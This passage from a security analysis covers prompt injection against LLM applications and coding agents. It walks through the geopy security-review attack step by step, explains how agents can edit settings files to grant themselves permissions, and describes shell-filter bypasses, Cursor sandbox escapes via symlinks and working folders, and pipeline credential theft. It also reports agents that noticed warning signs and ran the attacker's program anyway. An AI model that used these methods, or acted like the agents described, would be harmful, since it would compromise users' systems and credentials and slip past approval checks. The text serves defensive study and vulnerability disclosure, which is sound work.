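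The public records mostly follow this scheme. GCVE and INCIBE list Vanna's flaw under CWE-94. INCIBE lists LangChain's under CWE-74, a broader category for injection of any kind, and Fluid Attacks lists it under both CWE-74 and CWE-94. But the descriptions of both flaws mention prompt injection, so the same entry can be counted as code injection or prompt injection.

Microsoft's researchers favour the older view. They argue that the model in the hotel agent worked as intended when it turned a request into a tool call, and that the fault lay in a framework that trusted the result. The shop example supports them. Replacing `eval` with the small parser would limit the worst outcome to a wrong price, even if the model still followed an attacker's instructions. Keeping `eval` would be dangerous even with a model that never did, because an honest but oddly worded question could still lead it to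 write something destructive.

The seven applications that ran a command on request support the same conclusion. Their developers had connected a public web page to an interpreter through a model that writes whatever code people ask for. It is hard to identify any instruction that the researchers overrode, so "prompt injection" seems a loose term for using the applications as they were built.

Web developers learn early not to trust what strangers type into a form, but they may not be as wary of a model's output, which comes from a paid service in the format they asked for and is usually fine. A developer who has never heard of prompt injection may not realise that an attacker can control that output. JFrog makes a related distinction between "isolated" prompt injection, where the model isn't connected to anything that acts, and "integrated" prompt injection, where the model's output leads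 to commands or decisions.

The other argument seems stronger to me than any question of labels would suggest, so it deserves its own example.

Vanna needs the model to write Python programs. A program that draws a chart and one that lists the server's files are both valid Python, and parsing them doesn't show which one the user was allowed to request. The check that makes the calculator safe therefore has no full equivalent here, and the developer has to rely on limiting what any program can reach.

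So the older view fits best when the application needs only a value, such as a sum or a city, because the flaw is then ordinary code injection and an ordinary fix removes it completely. An application that needs whole programs must keep running the model's code, so prompt injection remains a separate problem there.

The label affects how a security team fixes the flaw. A team that regards the calculator's flaw as prompt injection will probably improve the system prompt, add a filter or switch to a more resistant model. These changes lower the attack success rate, but a visitor to a public website can try as many wordings as they like and read every reply, much like the adaptive attackers who defeated such defences in tests by Nasr and colleagues. A team that regards it as CWE-94 will change the code around `eval`, which fixes the flaw for every wording and every later model.

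OWASP still lists prompt injection and improper output handling separately, although improper output handling has dropped in its ranking. It advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends to the rest of the application. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre goes further and advises developers never to execute model output automatically. That advice is right for the calculator, but following it in Vanna would mean giving up automatic charts or having a person approve each program.

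Developers who can't give up the feature can run the code where it can do less harm, such as in the user's browser or in a sandbox without passwords or network access. The sandbox needs to be secured as carefully as the sink, as the copying function in Semantic Kernel showed. Even with a perfect sandbox, the attacker controls the program's result, so an injected instruction could still make Vanna draw a false chart.

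## Agents that have a command line

A coding agent has to install packages, run tests and start the program it is working on, so its developers give it a shell. Because the agent already runs the model's commands, an attacker only has to influence them and doesn't need to find an unsafe `eval` in the product.

Most agents have an approval step between the model and the shell. In the strictest mode, the agent shows the user each command and waits for permission. This gets tedious, so agents also let users approve some commands in advance or turn off permission requests. Claude Code and Codex also offer a middle option, which Anthropic calls auto mode and OpenAI calls auto-review. An AI classifier assesses commands that would otherwise need a person's permission, and the agent runs those that seem safe.

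### A security review that ran the attacker's program

The AI Now Institute's July 2026 *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on both modes. (The institute studies the social effects of AI and often criticises the companies that make it.) The researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library that looks up the coordinates of addresses, then asked the agent to test the folder's security. Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise this use, and a cautious developer might well try it before adopting an unfamiliar library.

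The attack went as follows:

1. The agent explored the folder and read the README, where the researchers had added a short passage recommending a script as the project's security checker.
2. The agent opened the script and found references to three well-known tools for checking code, along with a line that started a compiled program from the same folder.
3. The agent inspected that program. Compiled programs are hard to read, but next to this one was a source file of the same name containing a harmless code checker, and the researchers had made the two look related. The agent concluded that the program was safe.
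4. The agent ran the script without asking the user, and the script started the researchers' program. In some runs, the agent started the program directly.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* gives three reasons why the automatic check treated the script as routine. The script referred to familiar tools, the program seemed to come from harmless source code, and the documentation presented the process as normal practice. The user had also asked for a security test, and the script was the project's own security test. A classifier that blocked every script in a project would make auto mode nearly useless, because running a project's scripts is a large part of a coding agent's work.

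The researchers developed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked without changes on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files were not part of the official geopy, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source, but both ran it anyway. A human reviewer who noticed these problems would surely have stopped, so the models' judgement failed in those runs more than their perception did.

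The brief says that the attack succeeded "numerous times" but doesn't give the number of attempts, so there is no success rate to compare with those of other attacks. The researchers stopped once their program was running and did not try to break out of a sandbox or gain further permissions. If the agent had been working in a container, the program would have started inside it.

A more explicit attack would probably have failed. In May, the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, added an instruction for AI agents to delete its tests and code, but Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped. The geopy attack contains no sentence that orders a model to do anything. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the source code contained any prompt injection attempts, both said it didn't.

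This resembles the 0DIN case, in which an agent followed a repository's ordinary setup steps, but there is less reason here to call it a malicious download rather than prompt injection. The 0DIN developer asked for a working project, which means running its code. The geopy user asked for an assessment of code that might be malicious, and a human auditor would not follow a recommendation in that code about which program to run. The agent treated a passage in the material under review as guidance on how to review it, which is close to prompt injection in the narrow sense.

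The AI Now Institute concludes that an agent should not read untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that he agrees the weakness lies in how models handle language, but disagrees that it rules out AI for defensive work. He blames putting untrusted data, a shell and a sensitive environment in one process with only a classifier to guard it. The two positions are close in practice, because the institute's recommendation would also permit an agent that reads untrusted code but can't execute anything.

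### Agents that edit their own settings

Code editors usually keep some of their settings in text files inside the project folder, where coding agents also edit files. If one of those settings files determines what the agent may do without asking, an agent with permission to edit files can give itself other permissions.

GitHub Copilot had this flaw in 2025 (CVE-2025-53773). Injected instructions could make the agent change the editor's settings file so that all later tool calls ran without approval, even though the user had never chosen that mode. The researcher Johann Rehberger reported the flaw as part of a series in which he published one report a day. By mid-August, when Willison (2025) summarised the series in *The Summer of Johann*, it had covered ten products or product families, including Codex, Cursor and Claude Code.

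In Cursor, an editor built around an agent, a configuration file lists the user's MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Cursor asked for permission before the agent changed an existing version of this file, but not before it created a new one. If the project had no such file, an injected instruction could make the agent create one containing the attacker's command, which Cursor then ran as though it were starting a server (CVE-2025-54135).

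The same thing happened at Amazon a year later. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), a security bulletin, the agent in Amazon's editor Kiro could write to files that the editor executes automatically when somebody opens the folder. Tenable's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8, and Amazon fixed it in version 0.11. ThreatCluster's *AWS Kiro Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution via Hidden Web Text* apparently describes the same flaw, which an attacker could reach through invisible text on a web page that Kiro fetched. (The article is unreliable on details. It claims that the flaw has no CVE number, then lists one in its timeline.)

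These flaws split the attack between the agent and the editor. The agent only edits a file, which looks harmless and may need no approval. The editor later runs the command because it treats its own settings as trusted. A filter on the agent's shell commands would not catch this, because the agent never issues one.

Protecting the settings files requires knowing which files those are. Exploit Intel's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* covers another flaw, CVE-2026-48124, in which Cursor ran commands from a settings file that belongs to Claude Code. These commands, called hooks, run at set moments, such as when the agent finishes its turn. Protecting only the files with "Cursor" in their names would not have prevented this. The vendor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0.

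### Filters that read commands differently from the shell

Many agents run some commands without asking the user because they seem harmless, such as those that search for files or display text. The agent approves these commands by name, but some search tools have options that delete the files they find or start another program. An attacker's instruction can tell the agent to run an approved command with those options. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) describes how attackers can exploit such options in three popular agents, which the security company could not name because the vendors were still working on fixes.

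Amazon confirmed a case in its own products that October. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that the commands `find`, `grep` and `echo` could run without human confirmation, and that invisible characters could sometimes disguise what a command contained. The bulletin also says the attack needed an open chat session and deliberate access to a malicious file. These requirements limit the attack, though "deliberate" may only mean that the user asked the agent to look at a project.

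Other agents search each command for dangerous patterns and block any command that contains one. This can fail because a shell rewrites a command before running it. The shell removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs any commands nested inside it. A filter that searches the original text for the name of a deletion command may therefore miss one that appears only after the shell has rewritten the text.

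Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a survey from June 2026, tested eleven popular open-source agents against five classes of such tricks. The security company reports that ten of the eleven left the path to the shell exploitable. That sounds like ten broken filters, but the ten failed in quite different ways:

| Protection | Agents | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that searches the command's original text | 3 | The shell turns the text into something else |
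| A filter that first splits the command into parts | 2 | It misses some nested commands and harmful options |
| No filter, only approval by a person | 3 | An automatic mode removes the approval |
| A container | 2 | A documented local mode runs commands outside it |
| A filter that follows the shell's rules more closely | 1 | It held in the default mode |

So only five of the agents had a filter that an attacker could fool, and the other five relied on a person or a container that users can switch off. The worst filters were opencode's, which let through all 16 test cases, and Goose's, which let through 22 of 23. Cline's optional filter let through 2 of 13 cases when the user had listed both permitted and forbidden commands, and 8 of 13 when the user had listed only forbidden ones.

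Continue was the exception. Its filter splits a command into the parts that the shell will use, examines nested commands, and asks the user whenever it finds a variable it can't assess or output that goes into an interpreter. In the editor, none of 24 attack commands ran without the user being asked first. The command-line version uses the same filter, but its automatic mode ignores the filter's requests to ask the user, and in that mode 18 of the 24 commands ran or would have run.

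Adversa AI says the attack works only if the model writes the harmful command and the agent is either in an automatic mode or outside its container. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the company used for all its live tests, refused direct requests to delete files but wrote the same commands when they appeared as a normal step in a project's build instructions. A malicious repository can sometimes turn on the automatic mode with its own configuration file.

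Longer lists of forbidden patterns won't fix the first kind of filter. Even parsing the command perfectly has limits, because a command that starts a project's script contains very little information about what the script does. In the geopy attack, for example, the classifier interpreted the command exactly as the shell did.

### Sandboxes with a way out

Cursor runs its agent's commands by default in a sandbox, a protection that doesn't depend on judging commands correctly. In 2026 the security company Cato Networks found two ways to escape the sandbox, which it named DuneSlide. SecurityWeek's *Critical Cursor AI Code Editor Flaws* lists them with a CVSS score of 9.8.

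The first concerns the folder in which a command runs. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-50548*, the sandbox let a command write to its working folder, and the agent could choose that folder through a tool-call parameter. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent choose a sensitive folder elsewhere on the machine, and the sandbox would let the command write there. The sandbox enforced its limits correctly, but the model could change them by choosing the folder.

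The second flaw, described in Debian's *CVE-2026-50549*, involves symbolic links. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so a program that writes to the link changes the file it points to. Before the agent writes anything, Cursor works out where the path leads and checks that the destination is inside the project. If Cursor couldn't work out the destination, it used the path as written and skipped the approval. An agent under an attacker's influence could create a link leading out of the project, prevent Cursor from working out where it led, and write through the link. A safer design would refuse to write when the destination can't be determined.

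Either flaw lets the attacker write files. To get code execution, the attacker then overwrites the helper program that Cursor uses to set up the sandbox, so that later commands run without the sandbox. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) and *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), this needs "no user interaction beyond a benign prompt". Both records attribute the attack to a "malicious agent", presumably meaning an ordinary agent that follows an attacker's instructions. The records each include an assessment from late June that lists no known exploitation. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0.

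A file can also do damage after the agent has finished, if a program outside the sandbox reads it. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes such escapes. Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* reports related flaws on Windows in Cursor's command-line tool, Kiro, Codex and Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. The cause is the order in which Windows looks for programs. If a project folder contains a file with the right name, a tool may start that file instead of the intended program.

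Cymulate found that a user's web search was enough to make Codex execute code outside its sandbox. The agent read an attacker's page during the search and saved a file in the project folder, and Codex executed that file the next time it started. The flaw was still unpatched on 20 May 2026.

### Agents in build pipelines

Software teams use automated pipelines to build and test each proposed change on a server, and many have added coding agents to review changes or sort incoming reports. Nobody is there to approve the agent's commands, so it runs in an automatic mode. The server also holds the passwords and access tokens needed to publish the finished software.

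Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue (a bug report or feature request) in a public project. If an agent reads new issues, a stranger can put text in its context window without contributing any code, even if nobody on the team opens the issue. The ticket assistant has the same problem, but this agent also has a shell and credentials.

Adversa AI built such an attack in its laboratory using a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. The pull request altered a build file so that the test command first deleted the server's cloud credentials. The agent read the file and reasonably decided to run the tests, which deleted the credentials. SecurityWeek quotes one of the researchers warning particularly about pipelines, "where 'auto-yes' modes are default".

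At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Novee Security presented flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex that affect this kind of automation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) reports that all the flaws were in the software around the models, which controls tools and permissions. The researchers found that the default settings allowed commands an attacker could misuse.

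The consequences differed:

- The Gemini CLI flaw had the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. An attacker could steal a GitHub token from the process that had started the agent, and with it could have changed the main repository of Gemini CLI itself. Everyone who then installed or updated the tool might have received the attacker's version.
- In Codex, a mistake in how the software marked files as read-only let the agent rewrite AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that Codex reads before each task. One successful injection could thus influence all later tasks in that project.
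- Claude Code had three flaws. Between them they allowed remote code execution, the reading of arbitrary files, and the theft of API keys and GitHub tokens.

One of the three Claude Code flaws is numbered CVE-2026-54316, but reports differ on what the number covers. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* lists it beside both remote code execution (RCE) and credential theft. Mynavi News assigns it to a single flaw that lets an attacker steal API keys, and only by abusing an outside service at the same time. Mynavi's account is more specific and also explains the difference, since eSecurity Planet has one row for each vendor and so lists the combined effects of all three flaws beside the only number. On this evidence, CVE-2026-54316 should not be counted as an RCE flaw.

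All three vendors released fixes before the talk, and Google changed which folders Gemini CLI trusts when it runs without a user. eSecurity Planet warns that organisations with similar default configurations may still be at risk.

### How often agents obey

A demonstration needs to work only once, so these cases don't show how likely an agent is to run an injected command. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tried to measure this for Cursor and GitHub Copilot. (The first author is Yue Liu, not the Tong Liu of the LLMSmith study.)

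The researchers put their attacks in coding rule files, which tell an agent about a project's conventions, such as how to name files. Developers often download these files from public collections. The researchers wrote 314 payloads based on 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of what real attackers do once they are inside a system. Most payloads described an action in plain English, such as creating a new user account, and the agent had to find the right command itself. In each test, the researchers gave the agent a project with a rule file containing a payload, asked it to improve the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands it ran in the next three minutes.

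These are the results for one TypeScript project:

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The paper gives two figures for Cursor with Gemini, and the lower one is probably right because it and the listed failures add up to 100 percent. The figures for Cursor with Claude add up to almost 104 percent, so that rate may be slightly off too. In four other projects, the rates were between 66.9 and 84.1 percent when Cursor chose the model automatically.

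The choice of editor affected the results more than the choice of model. Gemini followed the injected instructions in roughly three quarters of the tests in Cursor but only 41 percent in Copilot, while switching models within one editor changed the rate much less. The reason is unclear because both products are closed, but Copilot presumably gives the model different instructions or handles rule files differently.

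The definition of success was generous. The researchers compared the command the agent ran with the one they expected, and counted an attack as successful if at least a fifth of the command's parts matched, or if any part matched other than routine preparation such as changing folders. They checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found the automatic classification 99.1 percent accurate by this definition. But only 89.6 percent of the successes carried out the whole intended action. If that share was the same throughout, the success rates for complete attacks would range from about 37 to 75 percent.

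Many of the actions were also mild. "Discovery" techniques, such as listing the machine's environment variables, succeeded 91.1 percent of the time. Sending data out, which matters more to a victim, succeeded 55.6 percent of the time, but that figure comes from only nine payloads.

The researchers had turned off every approval prompt, so the figures apply to users who do the same. Liu and colleagues argue that approval prompts would not stop the attack, and cite flaws in Claude Code and Copilot (CVE-2025-65099 and CVE-2025-62222) that let commands run before a trust dialog appeared. They also had the agent write the commands into the project's source code, where they would run whenever a developer started the program. In 88.2 percent of 314 tests, the resulting file contained the malicious pattern. A developer who reads the changes could still catch it, but no prompt to approve a shell command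 would appear.

In a smaller test with 20 payloads, 15 to 19 worked when they presented the action as compulsory, and at most one worked without that framing. These attacks were fixed and not adapted to any particular model, so the results could understate what a determined attacker would have achieved in 2025. For the same reason, they are weak evidence about newer models that may have learned to ignore this framing.

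Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) studied a harder version of the problem in *SKILL-INJECT*. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that teaches an agent a task, such as making presentations, and users install skills from public marketplaces. Everything in a skill's main file is an instruction that the agent is supposed to follow, so a defence that teaches a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't help the agent tell good instructions from bad ones.

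The benchmark has 202 combinations of an injection and a task. In 76 of them, the injection is plainly harmful, such as an order to encrypt the user's files and send the password elsewhere. In the other 126, whether the injection is harmful depends on context. One example is an instruction to copy every edited presentation to a central backup server, which is good practice if the company owns the server but is otherwise theft.

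| Model | Obvious injections, one run | Success at least once in five positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

For the last column, the researchers tried the injection in five places in the skill file and counted a success if any of them worked. The columns use different sets of injections, so they aren't exactly comparable, which is why Haiku's rate can fall with more attempts. Haiku, the smallest Claude model, was the most resistant. GPT-5.2-Codex, the programming version of GPT-5.2, followed the injections more than twice as often as GPT-5.2 did.

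The injections that depend on context succeeded between 41 and 79 percent of the time when the agent had no further guidance. This is hard to call a failure, because an agent can't tell whether the backup is legitimate without knowing whose server it is. The researchers repeated the tests with an explicit company policy. In a comparison of three models, a policy forbidding the action reduced the rate from 46.8 to 26.1 percent, and a policy permitting it also reduced the rate, to 43.1 percent. Some models seem to become more cautious whenever a prompt mentions security.

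Attackers succeeded more often when they hid the harmful part in a script that the skill told the agent to run. Context-dependent injections succeeded 71.8 percent of the time with a script and 53.8 percent without one. For obvious injections, the rates were 62.8 and 53.7 percent. The paper's text gives an average gain of over 30 percentage points, which its table doesn't support. The agent often ran the script without looking inside it first. In the geopy attack a few months later, the agents did look, but the attackers had prepared for that.

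Later tests on newer models found much lower attack success rates, such as 0.2 percent per attempt for Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, which includes coding scenarios. Part of the difference is surely real progress. But that benchmark tests a fixed list of indirect injections, so the result doesn't show that Opus 5 would refuse to follow a plausible line in a skill file or a README that recommends a security script. Nobody seems to have published a success rate for the geopy attack on any model.

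### Reports that vendors closed

Vendors and researchers often disagree about whether such an attack exploits a flaw in the product or a mistake by its user. The clearest dispute concerns GhostApproval, which the security company Wiz published in July 2026. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) explains that a malicious project contains a symbolic link with a harmless name, and its README contains an instruction for the agent to add a line to that file. The link sends the line to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine, such as the list of keys that allow remote login.

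Wiz tested six coding assistants. In several of them, the approval box showed a harmless file name instead of the real one, so even a careful user who clicked "Accept" would have approved a change to the wrong file. Claude Code had identified the real file in its reasoning, but its approval box did not show it. Windsurf changed the file before showing its "Accept" and "Reject" buttons, so "Reject" could only undo the change.

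Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had no fix when Wiz published it. Anthropic rejected it as "outside our threat model", because the user had chosen to trust the folder at the start and then approved the edit. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, current versions of Claude Code work out where a link leads. Anthropic told reporters it had added a warning about links in February, before Wiz's report, as routine hardening.

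The first half of Anthropic's argument has some force, because a developer who trusts a folder accepts that its scripts may run, and no vendor can protect somebody who knowingly runs a stranger's code. The second half is weak. A person who agrees to change one file has not agreed to change another, so the approval box has to show what the user is approving if the approval is to count as the user's decision.

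Cursor at first took a similar position on DuneSlide. Anti-Abuse reports that Cato Networks disclosed the two flaws on 19 February and that Cursor rejected the report four days later because its threat model didn't cover the misuse of MCP servers. Cato escalated the report, Cursor reopened it, and the flaws got CVE numbers in June and a score of 9.8. The geopy attack has no CVE number. It falls outside the disclosure policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the AI Now Institute contacted both companies.

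These decisions affect the public record. Amazon's version of GhostApproval is CVE-2026-12958. Cursor's is CVE-2026-50549, which it shares with one of the DuneSlide flaws, so two separate discoveries appear as one entry. Claude Code had much the same weakness but has no CVE for it. Comparing these products by CVE count therefore partly measures how willing each vendor is to call something a vulnerability.

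Users may wait a long time for a fix even when nobody disputes who is responsible. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) covers Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI install plugins. The agents let developers pin a plugin to a reviewed version but didn't verify that they had received that version, so an attacker could replace it with malicious code. This is an ordinary supply-chain attack that doesn't require manipulating the model, so it should be counted as a coding-agent flaw rather than a prompt injection. The security company AIR told all four vendors about the flaw in June. By mid-September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes and Microsoft had not. Google had retired Gemini CLI without fixing it, so every copy still in use remains vulnerable.

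## Whether prompt injection deserves first place: the practitioners' vote and the incident record

Vendors' decisions about which reports deserve a CVE now slightly influence the best-known ranking of LLM risks. In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, the first in which it weighed practitioners' votes against a record of incidents. Prompt injection ranked first, as it had in 2023 and 2025, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

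### How OWASP arrived at the order

The first two editions rested entirely on practitioners' judgement. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the first edition came out. People then thought that enough care would largely prevent prompt injection, as with SQL injection. Wilson says it is now commonly seen as unavoidable. Prompt injection has kept its rank since 2023, but the reasons have changed.

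For the 2026 edition, the project leads collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. They built classifiers to process the records, 6,639 of which (86 percent) had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The leads say the list is a consensus product, and a single noisy year of data shouldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They consider a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier when votes and incidents differ widely.

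It isn't obvious how prompt injection stays first under these weights. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells application security tools, describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry where votes and incidents fully agree. Presumably it came second in both. If OWASP simply averaged the ranks, prompt injection, which was first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, would get at least

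$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5,$$

while sensitive information disclosure would get $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 2 = 2$. The lower number wins, so sensitive information disclosure would come first.

Averaging scores instead of ranks can produce the published order. Suppose each entry gets a vote score $v$ and an incident score $w$, both between 0 and 1, and its total is $0.75v + 0.25w$. If prompt injection has a vote score of 1 and an incident score of 0, its total is 0.75. A rival with an incident score of 1 needs a vote score above two thirds to overtake it. So prompt injection could stay first if it won the vote by a wide margin.

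The project leads may instead have made an allowance for the low count. Secondary accounts disagree on this. Invicti says prompt injection kept first place mainly because of the leads' explanation for the low count, whereas ReversingLabs reports that the balance between the vote and the data determined every final rank.

### The argument from defensive effort

The leads call their explanation the "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes it as "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP argues that the public count understates the risk because attackers can reach a model wherever it reads untrusted input, and mature teams spend significant money on keeping them out.

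A simple formula helps to separate the possible reasons for a low count:

$$N = A \, (1 - d) \, r$$

$N$ is the number of prompt injections in the public record, $A$ is the number that attackers attempt, $d$ is the share that defences stop, and $r$ is the share of successful attacks that are recorded in a public database as prompt injections. OWASP's explanation is that $d$ is high.

The number of public incidents doesn't show how many attacks defences are stopping. Suppose one successful injection in ten becomes public. Ten public incidents could then mean that attackers made 10,000 attempts and defences stopped 99 percent of them, or that attackers made 200 attempts and defences stopped half. With the same number of attempts but no defences, successful injections would rise from 100 to 10,000 in the first case and from 100 to 200 in the second.

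OWASP is right about exposure, since an application that reads complaints, web pages or email can't avoid text written by strangers. Invicti adds that attackers can now hide instructions in images, audio and video, and that an instruction saved in an agent's memory can affect every later session that reads it. Risk also depends on what the application can do. Anyone on the internet can reach the furniture shop's complaint form, but if the ticket assistant is limited enough, the worst they can do is move their own complaint up the queue.

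The claim about spending is harder to check because neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs gives a figure, but it is plausible for large companies. However, Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If that is right, detection is an unlikely explanation for the low count. The two claims are compatible if mature teams mostly restrict the model's permissions, so that many injections succeed but do nothing that anyone would report.

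OWASP reasons that the count understates the risk because defences keep it low. That supports a high risk *before* defences, but if anything suggests a lower one after them. Measles, for example, is rare in countries where nearly every child is vaccinated. That is an excellent reason to keep vaccinating, but a doctor there wouldn't list measles as the likeliest cause of a fever. A team deciding whether it can stop worrying about injection needs to know the risk before defences, while a team deciding where to spend its next month needs to know the risk that remains. For the latter decision, the low count is evidence that something else may deserve the time.

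### What a count could show

By incident count, prompt injection falls outside the top ten, which OWASP attributes to good defences. If it had come first, OWASP would surely have taken this as confirmation of the vote. As the argument stands, no count could have refuted it.

The argument could still be right, because good defences do lower counts, but its support has to come from evidence other than the count. If defensive effort explains the low number, injections should be common among teams that make no effort, and a survey of incidents at small companies could test this. Injection through new channels such as images and audio offers another test. Invicti calls it "mostly undefended", so if attackers find it worthwhile, such incidents should become common before defenders catch up.

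SQL injection is an awkward precedent for OWASP. Developers had fought it for well over a decade by 2015, with a fix that works completely, and yet OSVDB's *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (2015) was written in response to a headline about such flaws surging to their highest level in three years. So years of effort against a flaw don't necessarily empty the record of it. (OSVDB, itself a database of vulnerabilities, objected to the statistic behind the headline because CVE doesn't promise to cover every public disclosure. The same caution applies to OWASP's count.)

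SQL injection flaws often turn up in published software, where each can get a CVE number, but many prompt injection flaws are in private assistants like the shop's and normally get none. The low count may therefore result from a small $r$ and be weak evidence about $d$. This seems a better argument for prompt injection's rank than OWASP's, because it doesn't depend on anybody's defences working. Unlike OWASP's, it also implies that companies' private incident files contain many more injections than the public databases do.

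### One attack, several labels

The value of $r$ also depends on how a classifier handles attacks that fit more than one category. In EchoLeak, an injected email made Microsoft's Copilot disclose private data, so it belongs under both prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. Vanna's chart flaw belongs under both prompt injection and improper output handling. OWASP's list mixes causes, such as prompt injection, with consequences, such as disclosure, and with conditions that make the consequences worse, such as excessive agency. If a classifier can choose only one category per incident and tends to choose the consequence, prompt injection will nearly disappear from the count even if it started a large share of the attacks.

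The open dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, which the GitHub user emmanuelgjr maintains, gives each entry a single attack vector, such as "prompt-injection", "rce" or "supply-chain", and a list of OWASP categories, which can have several items. An injection that ends in code execution has to be either "prompt-injection" or "rce" in the vector field, but its category list can cover both. Two analysts could therefore get quite different totals for prompt injection from the same file, depending on which field they count.

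The dataset also defines incidents broadly, including disclosed vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and red-team findings as well as real attacks. One of its sources is garak, Nvidia's tool for scanning language models, with one entry for each kind of test the tool performs. But the dataset merges entries with the same CVE number, so the two separate discoveries that share CVE-2026-50549 in Cursor would count once. The announcement of *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* gives a total of 7,725 entries, some of them vetted only automatically. That is very close to the size of OWASP's collection, but it doesn't show that OWASP used this dataset.

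OWASP's collection has some of the same limits. Part of it comes from vulnerability databases, so many of the 7,714 "incidents" may have had no victim. Invicti describes the data as a check on what is going wrong in production, but that description is too strong for the database entries.

Databases of AI harms have a different bias. MIT's *Incident View*, a tool for exploring reports from the AI Incident Database, warns that the reports are voluntary and vary in quality and detail. A chatbot that invents a court case makes a good news story, while a hidden sentence that moves a résumé up a ranking may never be noticed. Misinformation is therefore more likely to be recorded than prompt injection, whichever does more harm.

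### What the voters know

Advait Patel, a security engineer who runs another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote and the data measure different things: what practitioners worry about, and what has caused harm. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* puts the point less kindly. The company, which sells application security tools, argues that people in this line of work are used to thinking about attackers, while the most expensive failures in the record had no attacker at all. (The second half of this goes beyond the published numbers. A count of incidents shows which failures are frequent, and a frequent failure can be cheap.)

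There is still reason to trust the voters. A consultant who breaks into clients' AI assistants every month has evidence that never reaches a public database, because the clients pay for confidentiality. A vote is a crude way to pool such evidence, but it may be the only way to get at it.

However, the same consultant has also read the earlier editions, which have ranked prompt injection first since 2023. People who test for it, sell protection against it and hear talks about it will naturally find it important, and their votes then help keep it first. Outsiders can't tell how much of the vote reflects private evidence and how much reflects the attention prompt injection already gets.

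It is unclear which question the voters thought they were answering. First place is easy to defend if they were choosing the weakness developers should design for from the start, since prompt injection is a way into several of the other entries and nobody can fully remove it. If they were choosing the weakness that causes the most incidents, OWASP's own data contradict them. Readers do confuse the two questions. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells a platform for building internal software, tells developers to test for prompt injection and data disclosure first because they "remain the highest-incidence risks by a wide margin", although OWASP found the reverse for prompt injection.

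### The other entries

Only the top two entries kept their places:

| Entry in 2026 | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
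| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

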